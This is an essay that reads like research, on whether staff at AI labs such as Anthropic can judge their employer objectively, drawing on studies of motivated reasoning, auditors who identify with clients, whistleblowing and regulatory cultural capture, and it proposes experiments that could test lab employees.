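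Amodei's response to Coxon shows how little fear of AI conflicts with loyalty to Anthropic. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This now looks too harsh, since Anthropic later delayed its next major training run. Still, staff need little courage to share a belief that their chief executive has announced on television.

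According to paddo, Anthropic officially responded that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while Hubinger, its head of alignment science, told the public that it had no plan for the hardest problem. He said this when the company was reportedly weeks away from selling shares to the public. This is decent evidence that a financial interest doesn't stop employees from saying unwelcome things about the company's work. It is weaker evidence that they can judge whether having the company is better than not having it, because Hubinger could think that nobody else has a plan either.

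Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, rejected the argument that the company must race because others are worse, even after working among people who accepted it. In his interview with Mills, he said that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive and could help to justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh later described a similar pressure. Coxon was concerned that the pressure to race would make Anthropic cut corners, but he also said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone determined to make the company look bad would probably have left out.

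However, his case is a weak test of whether long attachment to Anthropic affects judgment. He says he had worked there for four months, though some critics say six weeks. He had less time to make close friends or build up pride in the company than someone who joined in 2021. But he had spent three years doing the kind of work he now considered reckless, so criticizing it meant admitting his own part in it.

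Resignations like his also change the mix of opinions among the remaining staff, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 doubt that it does good. Over two years, 40% of the doubters leave and 10% of the others do. The lab then has 180 doubters among 810 employees, and their share has fallen from 30% to 22%. An outsider who saw the staff become more confident in the lab might suspect motivated reasoning, when some of the people with the most independent judgement had left. Coxon's example therefore doesn't show that his former colleagues judge well, because people who reach his conclusion tend to leave.

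### Critics have identities to protect too

Critics of the labs can also lose something by changing their minds. A researcher who turned down a lab job on principle would have to accept that they gave up a lot of money for nothing. A campaigner for a halt to AI development might lose allies by praising Anthropic. The commenter who accused Carlsmith of contorting himself to justify his job has a pause sign beside his name, a common badge among people who want such a halt. He thought Carlsmith should work for an international treaty instead, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat.

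The philosopher Richard Chappell answered that Carlsmith probably just disagreed with the commenter about the strength of the objections. Chappell was inclined to side with Carlsmith and said he had no personal stake in the matter. Another reader pointed out that the accusation combined the claim that Carlsmith was wrong with the claim that he was rationalising an immoral decision. Readers can judge whether he was wrong by examining his arguments, but they have far less evidence about what he knew "deep down". A critic who is sure that he was rationalising may dismiss his arguments and feel that they have answered them.

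Coxon's opponents also looked for hidden motives. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the posts within 15 minutes. They took this as a sign of coordination, but paddo thought it showed an ordinary press embargo, and rightly added that the timing had no bearing on the support Coxon received from people still working at the labs.

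Gao admits that LessWrong has distortions of its own. Some people in the safety community go further and consider many of the community's strong opinions about what labs must never do somewhat arbitrary. If they are right, an Anthropic employee who resists those opinions may be showing good judgement, even though friendships and shares would also give the employee reasons to resist them.

This argument gives outsiders a reason to examine critics' claims as carefully as employees' claims. It doesn't show that employees judge well, because a bias in one person does nothing to correct a bias in another. Nor does it show that the truth lies halfway between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points:

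- Attachment shifts its employees' estimate by 6 points in the lab's favour, so they believe it lowers the chance by 4 points.
- Hostility shifts its critics' estimate by 1 point the other way, so they believe it raises the chance by 3 points.
- A listener who splits the difference concludes that the lab lowers the chance by half a point.

A listener who gives both sides equal weight can conclude that a harmful company is slightly beneficial. When the two sides are biased in opposite directions, the midpoint between their views is off by half the difference in size between the biases, so it is right only if the biases are equally large.

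Both sides could also share a mistake. Many lab employees and many of their fiercest critics belong to the same safety community and agree that AI could kill everyone. If they have badly misjudged that danger, the truth about the lab may lie outside the range of opinions a listener hears from them.

### When loyalty to a group improves judgement

Some philosophers think that identity-protective cognition can help a community, and sometimes an individual, to reach true beliefs, though they accept that it often supports false ones. They disagree with the usual objection, which is that a wish to defend one's group has nothing to do with whether a belief is true, so it can only make reasoning less reliable.

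When people with opposing loyalties argue, each side has a motive to look hard for evidence and for flaws in the other side's case. Stubbornness can also keep people working on a good idea while the evidence is still against it. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren faced ridicule for proposing that bacteria often cause stomach ulcers, because strong evidence seemed to show that bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid. Their theory is now well established. In a mathematical model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, a research community with stubborn members is less likely to discard a better theory too early, as long as its members share their evidence.

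The benefit depends on the groups exchanging evidence and using sound methods, and on their members giving up their position once the evidence against it is strong enough. Labs meet these conditions only in part. Their employees argue with critics on public forums, but confidentiality prevents critics from examining much of the most relevant evidence.

Even where the conditions hold, this defence doesn't show that employees judge well. A court may reach the truth even though each lawyer argues for one side, but nobody would ask either lawyer for an impartial verdict. Similarly, loyal employees may improve the public debate about their company by making the best case for it, but this gives listeners no special reason to accept their conclusion.

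A bolder defence holds that when members of marginalised groups protect their identity, their own beliefs can become more accurate. In the nineteenth century, medical experts agreed that strenuous exercise such as long-distance running was extremely dangerous for women. Women couldn't enter the races, so there was little evidence to the contrary, and a woman who followed the available evidence would have believed the experts. One who wanted to defend women's abilities would have looked harder for weaknesses in their case and been more likely to find the truth, because her bias would have partly offset the bias in the evidence.

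This reasoning doesn't apply to well-paid staff who defend their employer. Nolan reported that Anthropic's sale of shares could value the company at nearly $2 trillion. A company of that size can pay people to present it favourably, and it controls much of what outsiders and its own staff learn about it. The evidence employees see therefore probably favours the company already, and a wish to think well of the company biases their judgement in the same direction. The philosophical defence excludes such cases, in which members of a powerful group protect their identity and tend to add to the distortion.

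Employees may not feel powerful. After a week of hostile headlines, a lab researcher could easily feel part of a misunderstood minority and treat every criticism as ignorance or prejudice. People can be wrong about whether the evidence around them is distorted, and conspiracy theories depend on this mistake. So nobody can safely use the defence to excuse their own stubbornness.

The defence carries over better to employees who are attached to safety. Its logic extends to any group that resists distortion by powerful interests, such as a lab's commercial interests. When a company is about to release a model, most of the evidence that the model is safe may come from people who want to release it. A researcher who sees themselves as a safety person would look harder for problems than a neutral colleague would. Their suspicion could offset the others' optimism and lead the researcher to a more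 accurate view. Korbak and colleagues seem to have had this kind of attachment, since they were proud of OpenAI's mission and criticised the company in the mission's name.

The protection works only while the employee can distinguish what helps safety from what helps the company. Anthropic calls itself a safety company and treats commercial success as part of its mission, so an employee there could come to feel that whatever helps Anthropic helps safety. Their attachment to safety would then lead them to defend the commercial interests it should make them question. Coxon described something like this when he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well and had concluded that they must get there first. At a lab with a weaker reputation for safety, a safety-minded employee probably has fewer allies but may more easily notice when the company's interests conflict with the mission.

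An employee's conduct can suggest whether they are more attached to the company or to safety. Thomas says he has argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money. Someone who simply equated the company's success with safety would have had little reason to do that. Arguing for something that would let a rival take the lead would be harder for him and more informative.

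## Does group identity bend belief?

Much of the evidence for identity-protective cognition comes from Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied why Americans disagree about factual matters such as climate change and the effects of gun laws. If he is right, an employee might believe in their lab largely because the people around them do, without knowing that this is why. But Kahan studied the general public, and how far his findings apply to lab staff depends on why the bias occurs.

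### Kahan's theory

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, argued that a person can be better off for reasoning badly about public questions. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. One person's opinion on a public question has almost no effect on what happens. A voter who is wrong about climate change faces the same climate as one who is right.
2. A few factual opinions have become signs of which group a person belongs to. Someone who breaks with their group over one of these can look stupid or untrustworthy to people whose support they need.
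3. Being wrong about the facts therefore costs the person almost nothing, while disagreeing with the group can cost them a great deal.
4. So people tend, without noticing, to weigh evidence in ways that keep them in agreement with their group.
5. Good reasoners feel the same pressure and are better at giving in to it, because they can find flaws in unwelcome evidence that other people would miss. They should therefore be more divided along group lines than poor reasoners.

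As an example of the third step, suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding a policy, and the wrong policy would cost them $10,000. The expected cost of voting for the wrong policy is a tenth of a cent, and losing one friend over the question would be far worse.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, point out that if everyone reasons like this, the public may never agree on facts it needs to know. They also think the conditions for such reasoning are rare. Americans don't divide over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, because no group treats the answer as a sign of membership. On questions like that, people of all abilities mostly reach the view the evidence supports.

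The fifth step matters most for the labs, because they hire people for their ability to reason. If it were true, the cleverest employees would be the least reliable judges of their employer. It also conflicts with the more familiar explanation that people disagree about facts because they know too little science or don't think hard enough, which implies that careful thinkers should agree with each other more.

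### A test of open-mindedness

In Kahan's 2013 experiment, 1,750 American adults first took a three-question test designed to identify people who trust their first thought. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents but costs five, and only 13% of participants got this right.

Kahan then asked them to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Everyone read that psychologists believed it was. One group also read that in a recent study, people who accept climate change had scored higher on the test than people who reject it. Another group read that people who reject it had scored higher.

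| What participants read about past scores | Average rating by left-leaning participants | Average rating by right-leaning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change scored higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change scored higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

People on the left and right agreed about the test until they learned which side it made look better. Both sides then rated it lower, by similar amounts, when it made the other side look better.

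The evidence for the fifth step was weaker. Kahan compared participants who had answered two of the three questions correctly with those who had answered none. When the test reflected well on people who reject climate change, the gap between left and right was 28 percentage points wider among the higher scorers, with a margin of error of 19 points. When it reflected well on people who accept climate change, the gap was 8 points wider, with a margin of 11, so there may have been no difference.

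### Skin cream and gun control

In a study that became much better known, Kahan and Peters's team gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented experiment and asked what it showed. For some participants, the experiment tested a new cream for skin rashes. The numbers below come from a later version of the task by the political scientists Guay and Johnston, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023) re-analysed in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*.

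| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298, or 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128, or 84% |

Participants saw only the four counts and had to work out the shares themselves. The cream group was much larger, but people in it were more likely to get worse than people who didn't use the cream. Participants could easily conclude that the cream worked if they noticed only that far more cream users got better than got worse (223 against 75), or that more people got better with the cream than without it (223 against 107).

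Other participants saw the same kind of table comparing cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. It gave the number of cities in each group where crime fell and the number where it rose. In each version, the researchers swapped the column headings for half the participants, so the correct answer for some was that the cream or the ban worked, and for others that it backfired.

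This design makes the theory easy to test. Suppose the table is the one above, with "crime fell" in place of "rash got better". The shortcuts make the ban look effective. A typical liberal Democrat would be glad to see that, so they have no reason to look further and get the answer wrong. A conservative Republican dislikes the first impression, so they look again, and if they are good with numbers, they discover that the cities with the ban did worse. If the headings are swapped, the Democrat has a reason to look again instead.

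Overall, 59% of participants got the task wrong. The researchers measured numeracy (skill with numbers and the habit of using it) with nine short problems. Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% got the right answer in the skin-cream version, but only 57% did in the gun version.

To find where numeracy didn't help, the researchers estimated how much better a highly numerate person (seven problems right) would do than a less numerate one (three right).

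| Gun version | Advantage of the more numerate when the correct answer suited their politics | Advantage when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 percentage points | 3 points |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |

The two figures in the last column are too small to distinguish from zero. Numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer fit their politics, so the more numerate were also more divided. Among them, people whose politics fit the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics didn't. Among the less numerate, the gap was 25 points. In the skin-cream version, politics made no meaningful difference at either level of numeracy.

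The claim that numeracy makes the bias worse rests entirely on the 20-point difference between those two gaps. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the real figure could be as small as 4 or as large as 36. Unexpectedly, people of average politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to get the answer right when the data showed that crime had risen, perhaps because many people on both sides already expected a gun ban to fail. This complicates the interpretation, because participants' expectations, and not only their wishes, seem to have affected their arithmetic.

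### Whether better reasoners are more biased

Later research has supported the idea that people judge evidence by which side it helps, but two studies found no good evidence that people who are better with numbers are more biased in this way. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the numeracy experiment with a plan registered in advance, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for the same pattern in a large representative sample of Americans.

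In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres suspected that researchers had generalised from a few unusual topics, such as climate change. They asked two samples of Americans about 17 scientific and pseudoscientific claims that people believed to be politically divisive. Republicans and Democrats mostly gave similar answers. People who reasoned well tended to accept the scientific view whatever their politics, and basic scientific knowledge predicted beliefs more consistently than anything else they measured.

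Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments on climate change, where the parties do disagree, and asked participants to evaluate arguments in a partisan way. Even then, the better reasoners were no more divided than the others and, if anything, were less divided.

*Mind over bias* (2025) reports a preregistered study in which 504 people in Britain gave 4,963 ratings of news messages. Participants favoured messages that suited their views on several political topics and some non-political ones. The strength of this bias had little to do with how reflective they were, though on political topics reflective people were more likely to show slightly less bias than slightly more. In *Heart over mind* (2025), Trucharte, Valiente and colleagues showed people in Spain contradictions between what politicians had said and done, followed by information that excused them. Participants judged politicians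 from the other side more harshly, but reflective people were more willing to revise their opinion of right-wing politicians after reading the excuse.

The evidence is mixed. When Briggs and colleagues re-analysed Guay and Johnston's data, the effect they were studying was larger among more numerate people if they sorted participants by party or ideology, but not if they sorted them by position on the issue itself. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies on both sides and regard the matter as unsettled. The best guess is that skill makes little difference in either direction, so an outsider has no good reason to trust an employee more or less for being brilliant.

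The evidence for the basic bias is much stronger. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues (2019) defend their meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 51 earlier experiments. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that either helped or hurt their side. The topics included abortion, taxes, immigration and the death penalty. Both groups found the information more convincing when it helped their side, and neither group was clearly more biased. Guay and Johnston also found little difference between left and right, and their results held up when Briggs and colleagues checked them.

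### The objection from prior beliefs

People usually believe what they want to be true, so they may rate favourable evidence highly only because it fits what they already think they know. Scientists routinely, and rightly, judge evidence by what they already know. A physicist who reads that a laboratory has built a perpetual-motion machine will suspect a mistake, whether or not they want the claim to be true.

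A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a report finds that a lab's new safeguard works. Before reading it, a loyal employee is 80% sure that the safeguard works, and an outside critic is only 20% sure. Both assume that half of such reports are sound and always reach the right answer, and that the other half are careless and no better than a coin toss. Neither knows which kind this report is. Each can work out how much to trust it by imagining 100 such reports.

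| | Employee | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the safeguard works, before the report | 80% | 20% |
| Sound reports, out of 50, that would find it works | 40 | 10 |
| Careless reports, out of 50, that would find it works | 25 | 25 |
| Chance that this favourable report is sound | 40 in 65, or 62% | 10 in 35, or 29% |
| Belief that the safeguard works, after the report | 92% | 43% |

The employee thinks the report is probably sound and the critic thinks it is probably careless, though they read the same text and neither let their wishes affect their judgment. They agree that a favourable report is three times as likely if the safeguard works as if it doesn't, and both become more confident in the safeguard after reading it. An observer who saw only their ratings of the report might accuse them both of bias.

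Ditto and colleagues had tried to meet this objection through their choice of experiments. They left out studies that measured only what people believed after reading the evidence, since people who start with different beliefs should often reach different conclusions. They kept studies in which participants judged the quality of the evidence itself. In their view, quality can be judged by independent standards, such as whether a study had a proper comparison group, and a person who judged evidence only by whether the result fitted their beliefs could never learn that they were wrong.

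That is a good answer to someone who ignores the methods entirely, but a weaker one to the employee and the critic in the example, who disagree about quality and are both still learning. How much a reader should rely on their prior beliefs depends on how much of the methods they can see. A reader with a full description should give the result less weight than a reader with a two-line summary, who has little else to judge by.

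Better evidence comes from experiments that separate beliefs from wishes. Ditto and colleagues cite earlier studies in which participants had equal reason to expect good or bad news but were still more critical of the bad. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a recent experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants stated whether they thought a policy would work and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, and only some knew its results. Both beliefs and wishes affected the ratings.

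Even this doesn't fully separate the two. Someone may believe a policy works because they want it to, and then a researcher who subtracts the effect of the belief also subtracts some of the bias. Or they may support the policy because they have good grounds to think it works.

If people believed mainly what they wished were true, evidence should also do little to change their minds. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives, extremists or nobody in particular is most rigid. The researchers listed 44 ways to measure rigidity and could agree on only one, how far people change their minds when they see evidence. They then tested 6,181 Americans in two studies. Participants rated the accuracy of a political claim from 0 to 100,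 read about research that supported it, and rated it again.

Depending on the topic, between 54% and 68% of participants moved towards the evidence. In the first study, liberals moved by about 20 points on average and conservatives by about 18. Extremists moved slightly less than moderates. These small differences count against the idea that committed people ignore evidence. But the studies compared ideologies, not motives, and participants had just read one-sided evidence and may have felt they ought to respond to it. People can also move towards the evidence by less than it warrants.

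### People as advocates

Some philosophers accept that nearly every experiment in this field can be explained without motivated reasoning, but think motivated reasoning is still the better explanation overall. They compare a person who identifies with a group to the group's press secretary, who wants to make it look good and so collects arguments for it. Press secretaries can't invent things, because nobody would believe them, so they admit what they have to and interpret it as favorably as they can.

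If this account is right, people will be biased but still respond to evidence. They will concede a point when the facts are plain, but disagree about what the facts mean. During the Iraq war, for example, American Democrats and Republicans came to agree on roughly how many of their soldiers had died, and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. They still disagreed about whether the number of deaths was high or low, and about why the weapons were missing.

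The account also explains why people sometimes believe alarming things they wish weren't true. Party supporters exaggerate the dangers their party promises to deal with, because a bigger danger makes the party look more necessary. A lab employee's fear of AI might have the same cause.

The best evidence for the advocacy account comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign each participant a side to argue for. Participants' beliefs soon shift towards their assigned side. Because the assignment is random, differences in prior beliefs can't explain the shift. It could still come partly from the arguments people think of while preparing their case, but that would also affect an employee who defends their company.

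This account is hard to refute unless someone states in advance which opinions people will cling to and which they will give up. People may also trust their own side's sources for ordinary reasons, and those sources may be slanted. However, people often favour their side even when judging things no source has told them about, as when two groups of fans watch the same match and see different fouls.

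Group loyalty probably changes how people judge evidence, beyond the effect of their existing beliefs, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The answers people give in these experiments also may not reflect what they believe. Most participants answered privately online, so they weren't trying to impress friends. But they faced no penalty for wrong answers, and some may have chosen an answer to show support for their side.

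### What carries over to lab staff

None of these experiments tested people at AI labs, and Kahan's theory only partly fits lab staff. The biggest difference is in the theory's first step, that a voter's mistake about an issue like gun laws changes nothing. An employee's mistake about their company may determine where they spend the next ten years and what they help to build.

How much this difference matters depends on who suffers from the mistake. Suppose an employee has a one in ten thousand chance of changing a decision that would otherwise harm a million people. If they stay wrong, an expected 100 people will be harmed. That ought to make someone who took the job to protect people want very badly to be right. But almost none of that harm falls on the employee, who would suffer personally and immediately for disagreeing with colleagues.

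The employee is also unlikely to find out that they were wrong. Hutmacher and colleagues note that wishful thinking is limited when events can prove it wrong. A runner who overestimates their speed will learn the truth at the next race. An engineer who is wrong about whether some code works may find out within minutes, but they may never find out if they are wrong about whether their company makes a catastrophe more likely. People also bend evidence more easily when it is ambiguous. Lab staff are therefore probably good judges of whether a model passed a particular test, and worse judges of whether the world is better off with their lab in it. Being right about the first kind of question doesn't show that an employee is equally reliable on the second.

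Kahan's second step, that an opinion has become a badge of membership, is plausible for some beliefs at some labs. The awkward pause when one of Vendrov's colleagues said he was there for the technology suggests that worrying about AI was such a badge at early Anthropic. It is harder to say whether a good opinion of the company is one too. If several colleagues criticise the company openly and remain popular, criticism harms their standing less than the theory requires. Outsiders can see some of these cases, such as Hubinger's, but not what happens to less senior people.

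Safety-minded employees also belong to more than one group. A person might want to think well of Anthropic because they work there, but also want to distrust it because they belong to the safety community. Hutmacher and colleagues say that researchers often can't tell which of a person's identities or values is at work in a given situation. This was less of a problem in Kahan's experiments, because the two American parties take clear and opposite positions. For a lab employee, the theory predicts a bias but not always its direction.

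Lab staff also chose their group as adults, often recently. A newcomer may have many friends outside the lab and could leave more easily than a lifelong Republican could change parties. But even new employees may not be detached. In the advocacy experiments, people's beliefs began to shift after they had defended a position only briefly, and lab employees may have to defend their company to recruits, journalists and worried relatives from their first week.

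Expertise is the least helpful difference. The experiments on reasoning ability mostly used members of the public, who averaged 0.65 correct answers out of three on Kahan's test. Many AI researchers would presumably get all three right, and nobody has shown how bias varies among people at that level. Experts are not immune, since Hutmacher and colleagues cite research in which clinical psychologists favoured information that supported their own diagnosis. A researcher's knowledge still helps them understand the evidence, so their account of it is worth hearing even when one doubts their conclusion.

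### How to test lab staff

An experiment to separate wishes from prior beliefs among lab staff might go like this:

1. Recruit employees of two rival labs. Ask each person how likely they think it is that a certain kind of safeguard works at their own lab, and how likely at the other one.
2. Ask separately how much it would bother them to learn that it had failed at each lab.
3. Give everyone the same detailed description of an invented evaluation. For half of them, chosen at random, it concerns their own lab, and for the other half the rival.
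4. Ask them to rate the methods before they know the result. Then tell them that the safeguard failed, and ask them how likely they now think it is that the evaluation was sound.

The most informative employees would be those who initially thought the safeguard was equally likely to work at either lab. Suppose they put that chance at 60% and make the same assumptions about sound and careless reports as in the earlier example. Of 50 sound reports, 20 would find a failure, as would 25 of 50 careless ones. They should therefore give a report that finds a failure a 20 in 45, or 44%, chance of being sound, whichever lab it concerns. If those who read about their own lab said 30% on average and those who read about the rival said 55%, their beliefs about the safeguard couldn't explain the gap.

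An employee may reasonably distrust an unfavourable report because they know from working at the lab that outsiders tend to misunderstand its systems. General distrust of outside evaluators would already show up in the ratings from before the result, so an objection that appeared only after the bad news would be more suspicious.

A second experiment could use the advocacy method, giving employees a file of mixed evidence about their company. Half, chosen at random, would prepare to defend the company to a sceptical journalist, and the other half would prepare a neutral summary. Everyone would then privately estimate the chance that an outside panel would judge one of the company's safety claims to be correct. They would be paid for accuracy, so favouring the company beyond what they believed would tend to reduce their payment. If the estimates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage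 points, around 100 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference.

This would show whether defending the company makes employees think better of it, but not how much of their existing confidence came from defending it. The labs would have to let their staff take part, and a lab that expected an embarrassing result might refuse. Former employees would be easier to recruit, but they no longer have to defend the company at work.

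## Loyalty to colleagues and standing among safety researchers

An auditor's position resembles that of a safety researcher at a lab. Auditors check a company's accounts for investors and the public, but the company pays for the audit, and they may work beside its staff for months. Accounting researchers have studied whether auditors who feel close to a client are more lenient with it. Other researchers have studied employees who lie for their employer or report its wrongdoing. These groups are only roughly comparable to lab staff, and most of the studies measured what people did or would do, which can differ from what they believed.

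Many of the studies measure organisational identification, which is how much a person defines themselves by their membership of an organisation. *Leadership, religiousness, state ownership of an enterprise and unethical pro-organizational behavior* cites a common definition, "perception of oneness with or belongingness to the organization", and notes that people who identify strongly experience what happens to their employer as if it happened to them. An Anthropic employee who takes a hostile headline about the company personally probably identifies with the company. An employee who likes their teammates but isn't bothered by the headline still has friendships at stake, but less of their self-image.

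### Auditors who identify with a client

Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed 252 practising auditors. Those who identified more with a client were more likely to give in to the client's preferred position. Auditors with more experience or a stronger attachment to their profession were less likely to give in. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, found support for similar predictions among 141 Swedish auditors working outside the four largest firms.

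An auditor who gives in to a client may have been persuaded or may want to avoid a row, so giving in doesn't by itself show what the auditor believes. *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* distinguishes judgment from action, because an auditor can doubt a figure and still not act on the doubt, owing to incentives, personality or circumstances. Surveys also don't establish the direction of cause, since auditors may come to identify with clients whose accounts they already think are sound.

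An experiment comes closer to measuring belief. In *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer gave experienced auditors an ambiguous accounting problem and varied how strongly they identified with the client. Auditors with a stronger client identity agreed with the client more, but only if Bauer hadn't reminded them of their professional identity. A strong professional identity made no detectable difference by itself, so apparently auditors had to be thinking about their profession for it to help. The bias also appeared without a long relationship with the client, so it might appear in new lab employees too.

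A second experiment used a problem with a clear answer, and its results were inconclusive. There may have been too little data, but the results would also fit the finding that people distort evidence more easily when it is ambiguous.

Salterio, who has produced a similar effect in the laboratory, told the Smith School of Business that his participants had no money at stake. He said he had never met an auditor who wanted a bribe, but had met many who identified with the client's managers. This is good evidence that belonging can affect professional judgement without a financial incentive, but it doesn't show which has the stronger effect. Salterio expected identification to grow when real money was involved. Newswise, reporting on research of this kind, traced the problem to auditing firms' business model, because in the 1980s they had started to compete for clients by keeping them close.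 Much of money's influence may come from giving people a reason to become friends.

Some kinds of attachment seem to help people stay objective. Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, found that auditors who identified with a client were less objective, while those who were committed to it were more so. A committed auditor can care what happens to a client without feeling at one with it. If the same is true at labs, an employee who feels responsible for how Anthropic behaves might judge it better than someone who doesn't care, and much better than someone who feels that they *are* Anthropic. Unfortunately, the employee who feels responsible and the one who identifies with the company would both describe themselves as devoted to the mission, and even the one who doesn't care might.

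### Lying for an employer and reporting one

*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) examines employees who do wrong to help their employer, for example by lying to customers or destroying documents. In two field studies, people who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to do this if they also believed strongly in returning favours. According to *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an account from Bingham's university, BYU, the researchers were surprised that identification alone wasn't enough. An employee who believes in the mission may therefore be more of a worry if they also feel indebted to the company.

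Later research found a weak overall link between identification and unethical acts for the employer. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples totalling 8,861 participants and estimated a correlation of 0.188. If employees were split into halves on each measure, a correlation of that size would put about 56% of strong identifiers in the less ethical half, compared with 44% of weak identifiers. Length of service did not significantly change the link. *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour*, which covers 410 studies and 140,808 people, also uses identification to help explain why employees who are drawn to their organisation misbehave for it.

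Self-interest may matter more than loyalty. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) examines whether people who act unethically to help their employer do so mainly for the employer's sake or for their own. Such acts had an average correlation of 0.09 with characteristics linked to concern for the employer and 0.33 with those linked to self-interest. This counts against the view that affection for a company corrupts people more than greed does. However, self-interest includes more than money, since someone might lie for a company to win their boss's approval. These studies also concern misconduct rather than beliefs. A person who shreds a document to protect the company usually knows what they are doing, and may have an accurate opinion of the company.

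Loyal employees also speak up more. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, reports a positive association between identifying with an organisation and "voice", which roughly means offering suggestions and raising concerns at work. Someone who feels that the company is theirs has a reason to want it fixed. But speaking up is also conduct rather than belief, and an employee can complain often about how a lab runs its safety tests without asking whether the lab should exist.

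Taking a complaint outside is different, because colleagues may regard it as betrayal. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies of how people weigh fairness against loyalty when they decide whether to report wrongdoing. People's decisions varied with how they balanced the two values, both from person to person and when the researchers shifted that balance experimentally. The studies show that loyalty affected what people would do about wrongdoing, but they don't show whether it also stopped people from seeing it.

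Waytz and colleagues warned in an article for the general public that a five-minute writing task wouldn't make government contractors leak secrets. Their caution is justified, since reviews of earlier research had found no consistent relationship between people's moral values and whether they report wrongdoing. Waytz and colleagues also suggested describing whistleblowing as an act of "larger loyalty" to people who prize loyalty above all else. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) similarly argue that would-be whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties, and that thinking about a situation more abstractly can change their choice by drawing attention to the larger groups they belong to.

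At most companies, an employee who put loyalty to the public above loyalty to the company would side with the whistleblower. But at a lab that says it exists to protect humanity, an engineer who hides a problem to keep the lab ahead of a more reckless rival can also claim to be acting for everyone.

### Kwak's account of regulators

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) asked why American financial regulators so often took the banks' side in the years before the crisis of 2007–2009. He thought many officials had sincerely come to believe that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. He called this process cultural capture and proposed that it works through identity, status and relationships. The usual theory of capture is instead that an industry controls its regulators through material rewards, such as well-paid jobs later on.

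Regulators are more open to the views of people they see as belonging to their own group. Kwak describes a visit by a team from a new consumer-protection agency to a large bank, where an executive mistook someone for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," the person answered, but they worked for the bank's own regulator. At an AI lab, the people who look for dangers in a model and the people who want to release it already work for the same company. Safety researchers may think of themselves mainly as a check on the company or mainly as part of it, and Bauer's experiment suggests that the identity they have in mind when they look at evidence could affect how they judge it.

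Status can sway people even when it has nothing to do with the question. Kwak cites a culture in which great turtle hunters get more of a hearing on public affairs, though hunting skill is no guide to political skill. Bankers had wealth, glamour and mathematical theories that few officials could check. The equivalent at a lab might be a researcher who made a famous technical advance and also has firm opinions about China, or about how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead. Junior colleagues have good reason to defer to that researcher on technical points, and they could easily carry on deferring on other subjects.

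People find it hard to act against someone they will soon see again. Kwak quotes the blogger Steve Randy Waldman, who left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". Officials at least work for a different employer from the people they deal with, whereas a lab's safety staff may have to ask a friend on the next team to delay a release that the friend has worked on for half a year.

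Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most where regulators and the industry resemble each other and have many social ties, where the industry has prestige and an attractive social purpose, and where the issues are technical. Frontier labs meet these conditions at least as well as banks did. He also thought this kind of influence would be harder to reverse than bribery, because an official who wants money can always be outbid, while a person who has absorbed an idea from people they admire has trouble seeing where it came from. A lab employee who absorbed an idea this way would still hold it after giving up all their shares.

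Regulators are supposed to serve the public, so their agreement with banks calls for an explanation. Employees' agreement with their company is less surprising, because they are supposed to help it and people who disagree with its purpose mostly don't apply. The theory may therefore fit outsiders who check the labs even better than it fits lab staff.

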